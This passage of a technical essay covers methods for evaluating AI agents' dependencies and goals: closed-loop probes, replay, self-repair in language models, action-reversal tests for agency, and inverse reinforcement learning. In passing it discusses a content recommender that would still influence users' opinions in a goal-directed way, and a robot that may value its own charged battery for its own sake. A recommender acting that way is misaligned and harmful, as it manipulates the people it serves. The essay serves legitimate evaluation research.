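where sd is the standard deviation. In the example, a probe as large as the agent's noise gives a standard error of 1, or 10 percent of the true gain, after about 120 readings. A probe a tenth as large needs about 12,000. The larger probe is not very disruptive, because the agent cancels ten elevenths of it, and what remains moves the observation only as much as the agent's noise already does.

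When even a modest disturbance could cause damage, the tester can adjust the probe during the experiment. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for doing this in linear systems. The method chooses each probe value to minimize the expected error in the estimates while keeping the probe's effect on the output within limits the user sets.

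The probe must also vary enough. If an agent responds to the current observation with strength K₀ and to the previous one with strength K₁, you can learn only the sum K₀ + K₁ from a constant push. Engineers measure a signal's variety by its order of persistent excitation. A signal has order m if no fixed weighted sum of m successive values is always zero, unless every weight is zero. A constant has order 1, because the difference between successive values is always zero. A sine wave has order 2, a sum of eight sine waves of different frequencies has order 16, and a sequence of independent random values has every order. A more complicated response rule needs a probe of higher order.

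An agent with several inputs generally needs several probes. In Wingrove's last example, a pilot flew in formation behind another aircraft and could respond to the aircraft's roll and its sideways position. The position depended entirely on the roll because there was no significant outside disturbance. As a result, the two more general fitting methods could not separate the pilot's response to roll from the response to position. A third method produced an answer, but only by assuming the form of each response in advance.

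*Identification of the contribution of the ankle and hip joints* reports the same problem in simulations of standing balance. The experimenter must push the body in two independent ways to work out how the ankles and hips each contribute. A single push gave biased estimates at every noise level, so cleaner measurements would not have helped. Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers (2016), in *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks*, distinguish two requirements that apply here. The first is that probes enter at enough of the right places for the answer to be unique, and a richer signal can't make up for a missing probe. The second is that each probe varies enough for the experimenter to recover that answer from the data.

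A tester can tell the effects of several probes apart by giving each its own set of frequencies. Flach describes an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which people tried to hold a constant altitude above ground marked with lines. They could judge altitude from the angle at which the lines along their direction of travel spread out, and from how densely the lines across it were packed. A simulated headwind disturbed only the view of the lines across their path, and a side wind disturbed only the view of the lines along it. People made more altitude corrections at the headwind's frequencies than at the side wind's, even though the headwind did not change their altitude. They were evidently using the density of the lines across their path as a stand-in for altitude.

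### When a running loop needs no probe

Delays can make a probe unnecessary. If the agent's noise changes quickly and takes a while to come back around the loop, the noise in the current action is unrelated to the noise that shaped the current observation. Wingrove found that the bias was small when the pilot's noise stayed correlated with its own past for much less time than the delay around the loop. Hu and colleagues prove a related result for a linear environment under a fixed controller. Ordinary operating data are enough to identify the environment if the controller is complicated enough, or the delay long enough, compared with the environment's dynamics.

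Evaluators who use simulators can avoid feedback bias when they regress each action on the observation just before it, if the policy draws fresh random numbers at every step and the log records every step and everything the policy responds to. The bias returns if the noise persists from step to step, as it would if the agent's memory or an unrecorded object influenced many actions in a row. It also returns if the log records only averages over many steps.

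Knowledge of the system can also replace a probe. As dirt builds up in a heat exchanger, its heat transfer coefficient, which measures how easily heat passes between the two streams, declines. The controller hides this by making the hot stream hotter. Anantharaman and colleagues recovered the changing coefficient from simulated data without a probe. This was possible because they assumed they knew every other part of the physical equations, but an evaluator rarely knows that much about a policy.

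### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Engineers usually know the controller and want to learn about the environment, whereas an evaluator often has a good simulator of the environment and wants to learn about the agent. The algebra is the same with the roles exchanged. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems*, describe three families of methods:

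- *Direct methods* fit the relation between input and output as if there were no feedback. Given enough data, they find the right answer if they also model the noise correctly, but real noise is often too complicated for that.
- *Indirect methods* estimate how the whole loop responds to a probe, then use the half of the loop that the tester knows to work out the other half. In the example, one eleventh of the probe reaches y. This fraction is 1/(1 + GK), so if G is 1, K must be 10. A mistake about the known half carries over, and if G were really 1.25, a tester who assumed 1 would overestimate K by a quarter.
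- *Joint input-output methods* treat the action and the observation as two outputs of the same loop and model them together. The covariance ratio is a simple relative of these methods. Hwang, Agada and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of the Unstable Human Postural Control System*, used a joint method to separate the nervous system's part in standing balance from the body's mechanics, while disturbing people in two mechanical and two sensory ways at once.

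With limited data, estimates from joint methods can in theory have infinite variance. The covariance ratio has a similar problem when the probe is weak, because its denominator can be close to zero by chance. A tester should therefore check that the probe has clearly moved the observation before trusting the ratio.

Researchers have used neural networks to extend these methods to nonlinear systems. In *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) trained models of a simulated robot on data recorded while a known controller steered it to a target. They scored each model on how well it predicted the robot's movements with the controller removed, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position. As the measurement noise rose from 0.1 to 2, the score fell from 82.9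 to −7.0 for a direct method and from 86.7 to 60.9 for an indirect method.

With a weak probe and no noise, the direct method scored −28, even though its model looked accurate when the controller was connected. The controller had hidden the model's errors just as it hides disturbances. An evaluator who trains an imitation of an agent could make the same mistake by checking only that the imitation performs the task as well as the agent.

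For nonlinear systems, the indirect method leaves a bias proportional to the square of the noise, because noise still passes through the controller and back into the system. Applying the method to an agent would also mean treating the simulator as the known half of the loop. Meroi and colleagues prove that every model they consider is stable together with the known half, but only if the known half is stable by itself. Many environments aren't. For example, a car with its wheel turned slightly drifts steadily sideways across the road.

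For a nonlinear agent, K is also no longer a single number. Suppose a policy steers in proportion to its error but reaches its maximum steering angle at an error of half a meter. A small probe measures the steep part of the rule, while a large one measures an average of the steep and flat parts, so the tester should try several sizes. But if the policy controls its error well enough to keep it below ten centimeters, even a large probe will not show how it responds to an error of two meters.

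### Replaying observations and editing inputs

The tester can see that response by opening the loop, so that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. One way is to record the observations from a normal run and play them back to the agent. The agent's new noise cannot influence a recording, so for a policy without memory, a simple regression of actions on observations now gives −K. This works only if the agent uses fresh random numbers. If the simulator reuses those from the original run, the agent repeats its original actions, and the regression has the same bias as before.

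Replay is less reliable for agents with memory. Kennaway's first controller integrates its error with a gain of 100 per second. If a replayed temperature stays 0.01 degrees below the reference, the heater's output rises by 1 degree every second, or 60 degrees in a minute. In a closed loop, the room would have warmed, and that would have stopped the rise almost at once. The controller follows the same rule in both cases, but the replay has pushed it into a state it would never reach in normal use.

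An agent may also change its behavior because its actions have stopped working. Flach recounts that McRuer and colleagues found that people change their response rule to suit the machine they are controlling, although early researchers had expected a human operator to have one fixed rule. The combined behavior of person and machine stayed roughly constant. Someone watching a replay is in effect controlling a machine that doesn't respond, so there is little reason to expect them to follow their usual rule. A trained network with memory can also adapt within a run, even if its weights are fixed. A driving policy trained on icy roads might respond to a replay as if it were a severe skid.

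In *Brain-machine interface learning is facilitated by specific patterning of distributed cortical feedback*, mice learned to move a virtual cursor with the activity of selected neurons and were rewarded when it reached a certain position. At the end of training, the researchers ran playback sessions in which the mice no longer controlled the cursor. The mice appeared unable to maintain their earlier performance, which the researchers took as evidence that they had been actively controlling the cursor. Measuring the mice only during playback would have missed much of what they had learned to do.

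The tester can open the loop more precisely by overwriting a single observation, as in the search for causal links, recording the agent's next action, and then restoring its saved state. By repeating this with changes of many sizes, the tester can trace the whole response curve, including the parts that good control normally hides. Restoring the state also resets the agent's memory each time, so it cannot drift as it does in a long replay.

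The drawback is that an edited input may contradict the others. Suppose a policy estimates its speed from both the speedometer and the passing scenery, and responds to each with a strength of 5. On the road the two change together, so its total response to speed is 10, but editing the speedometer alone gives 5. The 5 is the response to the speedometer, while predicting how the car will behave in traffic requires the 10. A larger edit might produce a combination so unlike the training data that the response is irrelevant to normal driving.

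Most of a slow response can also go unmeasured if an edit lasts only one step. If Kennaway's controller runs in steps of one millisecond, a 1-degree error changes its output by only 0.1 degrees in one step, but by 100 degrees over a full second. The tester therefore needs to hold some edits for many steps, which brings back the problems of replay.

The two kinds of measurement fail in different ways, so each can be used to check the other. Wingrove did something similar by using the fitted rules to calculate how pilot and aircraft together should respond to a disturbance, then comparing the result with the response researchers had measured. If replay measures an agent's gain as 10 and G is 1, one eleventh of an injected disturbance should reach the observation when the loop is running. If one fifth gets through instead, the agent's gain in normal use is only 4, and the replay has measured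 a response the agent does not use when its actions have effects.

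## How to read an intervention that changes nothing

An evaluator covers the front camera of a self-driving car, and the car keeps to its lane as well as before. Even so, the car may normally use that camera to stay in its lane. It may have made up for the lost view by slowing down, or its side cameras may have supplied the same information. The cover may also have had an effect that the test was too weak to detect.

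| Explanation | Follow-up | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Active compensation | Look for an action that changed to oppose the disturbance | The car slows down when its camera is covered |
| Active compensation | Block that action | At a fixed speed, the covered camera makes the car wander |
| Active compensation | Record the first moments | The car wanders briefly, until it has slowed |
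| Backup route | Remove several inputs together | Covering the front and side cameras does far more harm than covering either alone |
| Test too weak | Collect more data | A difference emerges |
| No causal link | All of the above | No action changes, nothing emerges when actions are blocked or other inputs removed, and the data rule out any effect large enough to matter |

No single experiment shows that there is no link, so an evaluator can reach that conclusion only by eliminating the alternatives.

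As in the test for the controlled variable, the tester looks for an opposing action, but it is easy to miss. A tester who logs only the steering will not notice that the car slowed down. Once the tester finds a changed action, blocking it shows whether it kept the outcome steady. Holding the speed fixed might itself make lane-keeping harder, so the tester also needs a run at that speed with the camera uncovered.

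The brief response is less decisive. The log may show no departure even when the agent compensates, because a fast feedback controller may correct the error between two entries, and a car that detects the blackout itself could slow down before it wanders. An agent that takes a moment to switch to a backup could also depart briefly, so a departure alone does not distinguish compensation from a backup.

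### Two signals that carry the same information

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a reward. A lamp lights up and a tone sounds on the correct side. The agent follows the lamp if it is lit, follows the tone if the lamp is off, and guesses if there is neither cue.

| Lamp | Tone | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 100% |
| off | correct | 100% |
| correct | off | 100% |
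| off | off | 50% |
| wrong side | correct | 0% |
| correct | wrong side | 100% |

Someone who removed one signal at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both reduces the agent's performance to chance. The last two rows show that the agent prefers the lamp, which removal alone can't reveal.

The fall to 50 percent could also mean that the agent behaves erratically whenever any two signals are missing. The tester can check this by removing two irrelevant signals instead. The tester can also start with the two original signals off and restore one. Here, restoring either one brings success back to 100 percent.

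*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which parts of a network can combine, and the same scheme works for an agent's inputs:

| Combination | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | no change | failure | full recovery |
| AND: both are necessary | failure | failure | no recovery |
| ADDER: each contributes a share | partial loss | failure | partial recovery |

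*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that most methods for finding a circuit, the set of components behind a behavior, work by disrupting components and so cannot fully recover an OR gate. It demonstrates the problem with a toy network that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), which is 1 if x, y or both are 1, and 0 if both are 0. When both were 1, one of the paper's methods deleted the first input it tested, because the output did not change, and then had to keep the other. A second method also found only one input, and a third found neither.

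Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten inputs have 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. A tester who already suspects which input the agent mainly uses needs fewer tests, because they can remove that input and keep it out while testing the other nine.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A test that finds no statistically significant difference may have too little data to detect one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing, in which the tester first chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter, and then checks whether the data rule out changes that large or larger. The data support "no meaningful change" if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies between minus and plus the margin. The interval is 90 percent because the procedure combines two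 one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out an increase as large as the margin and one to rule out a decrease that large.

For two conditions with n episodes each and the same standard deviation SD, the requirement is

|observed difference| + t × SD × √(2/n) < margin,

where t is about 1.65 to 1.67 for the sample sizes below. Suppose that an agent's score has a standard deviation of 10 points and that the margin is 5.

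| Episodes per condition | Half-width of the interval | Largest observed difference that passes | Chance of passing if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.3 points | 0.7 points | about 21% |
| 70 | 2.8 points | 2.2 points | about 80% |
| 120 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points | about 97% |

With 30 episodes per condition, an observed difference is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 5.2 points, so an ordinary significance test would miss a true effect of 5 points more than half the time. Any observed difference between 0.7 and 5.2 points is inconclusive. With 120 episodes, a difference of 2.7 points would pass both the significance test and the equivalence test, so the effect is probably real but too small to matter.

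Running each episode twice in a simulator, with and without the intervention but from the same starting state and random numbers, can reduce the data needed. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for paired data in Lakens (2017), *Equivalence Tests*, implies that with 30 pairs the observed difference can be as large as about 3.6 points and still pass the equivalence test.

The margin should come from the hypothesis. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that halves a muscle's force, possibly by making the muscle more acidic. Earlier work suggests that halving the force this way would take a change of about 0.3 pH units, so a margin of 0.1 is strict enough to test the explanation. Similarly, if a car with no view of the road loses 40 points, a margin of 5 is strict enough to test whether the front camera is its only view. Lakens suggests that researchers with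 no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably test. That seems risky here because a small experiment would get a lenient margin, nearly 8 points with 30 episodes per condition.

Equivalence testing addresses only the possibility that the experiment was too weak to detect a change. A car that uses its camera will still pass an equivalence test if it compensates perfectly when the camera is covered, or if it has a good backup.

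### Compensation inside a neural network

Researchers also look for dependence by removing parts of the network, and the effect can again be misleadingly small. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Every component adds its output to a running total, which the model uses to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can therefore calculate how much a component directly contributes to a token's logit, then remove the component and measure how much the logit falls.

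In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They removed a layer's attention output by substituting its output on a different prompt. The leading token's score should have fallen by at least the layer's direct contribution, and by more if later layers relied on it, but it usually fell by less. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, and it is also known as self-repair.

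Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they removed single attention heads while models read ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes overshooting. They identified two causes of repair that can operate without another part of the model taking over the head's function. One is normalization, which rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a head often makes the total smaller, so normalization scales up what remains. This offset roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

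The other cause is that some later neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, and it looks as if the network has repaired 70 percent of the damage.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the undamaged model. They had four models judge statements true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, they varied it in steps from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer. If λ is 1 at the normal value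 and −1 at the opposite one, a later unit's contribution to the verdict follows

contribution = a + γλ,

where a and γ are constants for that unit and type of statement. A negative γ means that the unit opposes the signal. Of 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the responses at two intermediate values with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range.

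A backup that switched on only after damage would produce a threshold, so the straight line is good evidence against such a backup, but only on this one task and for units the researchers had selected because their outputs related to truth or falsity. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure might suggest. The difference may come from the type of intervention, because replacing a signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the running total, as removing it often does.

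Opposition between components is also common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. When they scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition rose or fell roughly in proportion. The pattern was absent early in training and developed as training went on.

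### Removing the backup or blocking the repair

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed several parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, at once. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Three attention heads contribute much of the model's preference for "Mary", but removing them lowered its lead over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. With those heads removed, the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

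To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of removing each head grew after they had removed the three main heads. This measure ranked a true backup above a random non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general. Their response also grew as the researchers removed more of the main heads, which fits the graded response Ahmad and colleagues describe.

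Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, blocked the compensation directly. They removed heads that help with the same kind of sentence in models of different sizes, then held the main compensating heads at their normal outputs. All the figures are in logits:

| Model size (parameters) | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the correct name's lead | Fall with compensation blocked |
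|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 (a slight rise) | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, blocking the compensation reveals almost all of the heads' contribution, whereas removal alone would suggest that they do nothing useful. In the two larger models, the fall with compensation blocked is greater than the contribution removed, so the rest of the network must have added to the fall.

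Larger models repaired less in this experiment, but *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) seems to find the opposite. It removed the five main induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Models lost between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the benefit they get from repetition, and two of the larger models lost the least. These losses aren't directly comparable, because five heads may be a smaller share of the relevant components in a larger model. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the size of the contribution removed. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, removing a wider group of 443 heads destroyed 97.1 percent of the benefit, while removing as many heads from outside the group destroyed only 2.9 percent.

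Researchers do not always find a backup for a circuit they remove. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding almost no replacements after removing the circuits that four models use to represent whether something is alive, though it notes that a backup spread over many components could have escaped the search. Further training can also change the amount of repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the self-repair of one GPT-2 head grew as the model trained further on sentences like the one about Mary and John.

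### Internal compensation and feedback through the environment

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass, the calculation that turns one input into one output. During the pass, information runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so the network can't use the result of its output to correct it. A feedback loop through the environment makes such corrections possible, so it can counteract errors caused by outside disturbances, such as a gust of wind, as well as errors from a damaged component.

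Internal compensation is complete before the agent acts, so it leaves no brief departure in the agent's behavior. To detect it, the tester has to hold later components at their normal outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did. To distinguish internal compensation from compensation through feedback in a simulator, the tester can restore a saved state, remove the component for one step and look at the next action. If that action changes but the outcome of a whole episode does not, feedback is probably hiding the effect. If the action also stays the same, the agent may have compensated internally or used an internal backup, or the action may not depend on the component.

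Both kinds of compensation can operate at once. Suppose a component contributes 1 degree of steering, and later layers make up 0.7 degrees when it is removed. The steering command changes by 0.3 degrees. If feedback then cancels nine tenths of the effect on the car's position, only 3 percent of the component's direct effect remains visible. A language model writing a long answer is also in a feedback loop, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and it may correct a mistake a few words later.

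Removing a component therefore measures how much worse the network performs without it, which can be much less than the component normally contributes. Rushing and Nanda think this error is often tolerable when the aim is only to find the important components, because the network usually compensates only partly and a few components matter far more than the rest. But seeing no change after a removal is a poor basis for concluding that an agent ignores a variable. Changing the variable in the agent's input is often a better test of what the agent tracks, because the altered value reaches both the main components and their backups.

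## Testing for goals by changing what actions do

Besides pushing on an agent's surroundings, altering its inputs or removing its parts, testers can change what its actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a company that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a purpose-made plug would, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

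### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues' simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise, and the mouse can't see which.

A mouse that chooses to go right finds the cheese if it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left. Its probability of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right. But a mouse that just likes the right-hand square, or goes right out of habit, would do the same. The table shows what each mouse would do if the experimenter reversed the ice, the cheese or both.

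| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese, choosing right / left | Wants cheese | Wants the right-hand square | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 / 0.30 | right | right | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 / 0.70 | left | left | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 / 0.70 | left | right | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 / 0.30 | right | left | right |

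Reversing the ice exposes a mouse that acts from habit, and reversing the cheese exposes one that likes the right-hand square. The last row checks for a mouse that changes direction whenever it notices anything new. A mouse that matches the cheese column in all four rows is probably aiming at cheese. A mouse that never switches is harder to interpret, because it may want the cheese but not know that the ice has changed.

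### Changes before and after the policy is set

A *pre-policy intervention* happens before the agent settles on its policy, so the agent can adapt to it. A *post-policy intervention* happens afterwards, when the agent can no longer adapt. If the mouse goes through the grid many times and learns from each run, changing the ice for every run is a pre-policy intervention. Pushing the mouse into the left-hand square on one run, after it has finished learning, is a post-policy intervention. A gust of wind during a test drive is also a post-policy intervention if the driving policy no longer learns.

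To represent both kinds in one causal graph, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*. The ordinary variable is what happens on a single run, such as the direction the mouse chooses, and the mechanism variable is the rule that produces it.

```
direction chosen ──► position ──► cheese found?
       ▲                ▲               ▲
       │                │               │
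  mouse's rule ◄──── the ice     cheese placement
       ▲                                │
       └────────────────────────────────┘
```

The arrows from the ice and the cheese placement to the mouse's rule mean that the mouse would choose differently if either changed. A habitual mouse would have the same graph without those two arrows.

### From experiments to decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for discovering such a graph and then labeling the decisions and goals in it:

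1. Take two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. Repeat for every pair in both directions, including the mechanism variables.
2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the response survives when the variable behind the change no longer affects anything further along. For the ice, this means handing out cheese without regard to the mouse's position. If the mouse wants only cheese, it will now ignore changes in the ice. It would still respond to changes in the cheese placement, because nothing lies beyond the cheese.
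3. Check that the response disappears when the choice itself has no effects, for example when the mouse's position no longer depends on the direction it chooses.
4. Where an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its start a goal and the one at its end a decision. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

In the example, only the arrow from the cheese placement passes both checks, so the cheese is the goal and the mouse's position is only a means to it.

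The second step could also help with the delivery robot that keeps its battery charged. A tester could power the robot by cable, so that deliveries no longer depend on the battery, and then swap the dock that charges the battery with one that drains it. If the robot still goes to whichever dock charges the battery, it may want a charged battery for its own sake, provided it knows that the cable makes charging unnecessary.

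Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the correct graph under several assumptions, mainly that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way, that they break ties consistently, and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism as needed. The procedure can fail when agents share a goal. For example, if a robot assists a person and has the same goal, the procedure attributes all their decisions to a single agent.

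Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to examples by reasoning, not by experimenting on trained systems, but this is enough to find a possible mistake in an earlier safety analysis. Designers had proposed that a content recommender maximize the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the designers train the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model's predictions, and so what the recommender learns to show. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the recommender would still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

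### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat passes the test for the controlled variable because it offsets the effect of open windows and cold weather on the room's temperature. But if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is too cold, and leave it on as the room gets colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewired heater would probably have built a different thermostat.

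In the equation y = Gu + v from the discussion of response rules, the test for the controlled variable changes the disturbance v, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test changes G, the effect of the action. The tester needs a change in G that makes the old policy fail, such as reversing its sign. Halving the heater's power may not do this, because it has the same effect as halving the gain, and a thermostat with a high gain would still hold the temperature almost steady under its old policy.

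The tests are consistent with each other. The thermostat does hold the temperature steady, but it cannot learn what the heater does, because its designers built the heater's effect into its control rule.

Most policies trained by reinforcement learning are frozen once training ends. For example, a driving policy would steer the wrong way if someone reversed the steering after training. Retraining would correct this, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, but usually not the policy it produces.

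Retraining mostly shows an evaluator the goal of the training process, which the designers already know because they wrote the reward. The policy may have learned a different goal. For example, the maze agents' target objects always had the same color and shape. If the designers swapped the controls for left and right and retrained, the new agents would reach those objects as reliably as before, whether they followed color or shape.

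Some frozen policies can adapt, however. If some of the training cars had reversed steering, a policy with memory could learn to turn the wheel slightly at the start of each drive, see which way the car moves, and steer accordingly.

### Language models that adapt within a conversation

A language model can also adapt without any change to its weights, because everything earlier in the conversation is part of its input. Suppose a model plays a text game in which the commands "left" and "right" have switched meanings. A capable model may swap its commands to compensate after a move or two.

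Whether this makes the model an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense depends on what counts as its policy. They discuss a simple learning algorithm that repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward, and they treat its rule for choosing in each round as something that earlier rounds can change. If each move in the game is a round, the language model adapts its policy. But if the policy is the fixed function from the whole conversation to the next command, the model is only responding to an observation, as a thermostat responds to cold. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that an observer can describe any policy as adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behavior count as adaptation.

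An evaluator can run the mouse experiment on such a model without retraining it. The main difficulty is how the model learns of the change. If the evaluator announces that the commands are reversed, the model may switch only because it treats the announcement as an instruction. The evaluator can avoid this by letting the model discover the reversal from the results of its own moves, but then a failure to switch may mean only that the model did not detect the reversal. The evaluator can check this by asking the model, in a copy of the conversation, what its next command would do.

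### Why one behavior fits many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from an agent's behavior, but many reward functions usually fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, does not change what the agent should do. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behavior, because the agent has nothing to gain or lose, so no experiment can rule it out.

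The remaining ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever this does not lengthen the trip. Moving the walls can reveal whether the agent values y, and how much.

Suppose the agent discounts rewards by 20 percent for each step of delay. If it chooses y 4 steps away over x 11 steps away, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, of what x is worth. If it chooses x when x is only 10 steps away, y is worth at most 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent, of what x is worth.

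Amin and Singh prove that this approach can work quickly if the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and gambling on ending up in either the best or the worst. The odds at which it is indifferent between the two options give the state's value. One experiment can test many states at once and halve the uncertainty about each, so about 20 experiments would measure the rewards of 100 states to within 1 percent of the full range.

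They also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls, in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best estimate of the rewards was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square. After 25 mazes that an algorithm chose to be informative, the largest error was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random.

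A second environment helps identify the reward only if it differs from the first in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that observing a single expert in one environment isn't enough to identify the reward, and that at least two sufficiently different environments are necessary.

Changing the environment can't remove all ambiguity about the reward if rewards can depend on moves between states as well as on the states themselves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, apart from an adjustment for discounting. This never changes which policies are best, so we can't tell from behavior whether the bonus is part of the reward.

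These results assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly optimally, in each new environment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that language model agents do. The assumption is also poor for a frozen policy in an unfamiliar maze. The policy may turn the wrong way because it never learned what to do there, not because it has a different goal.

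### Measures of goal-directedness

A different approach is to measure how strongly a system's behavior points to a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do this by asking how well the hypothesis that a system pursues a goal predicts what it does. Their simplest mouse knows which side the cheese is on and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. They imagine a range of mice that all respond to the value of cheese, but with different degrees of reliability, and pick the one that best predicts the real mouse. Here, that is the one that also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's actual moves, minus the same average for a coin toss:

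(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are equally predictable from the value of cheese. The score measures evidence, so at 0.19 per move, ten moves would typically favor the cheese hypothesis over random movement by about seven to one.

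MacDermott and colleagues also tested optimal policies in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, where the agent had to reach a goal region without falling. They made the task easier by lengthening the goal region.

| Squares in goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
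| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The best-fitting reward should never score lower than the true reward, but the search for it can miss the best reward, as it did in the first row. The true reward's score mostly falls as the target grows, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The best-fitting reward's score stays high because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts this better than the true reward does. The goal with the highest score can therefore be narrower than the one the policy was optimizing.

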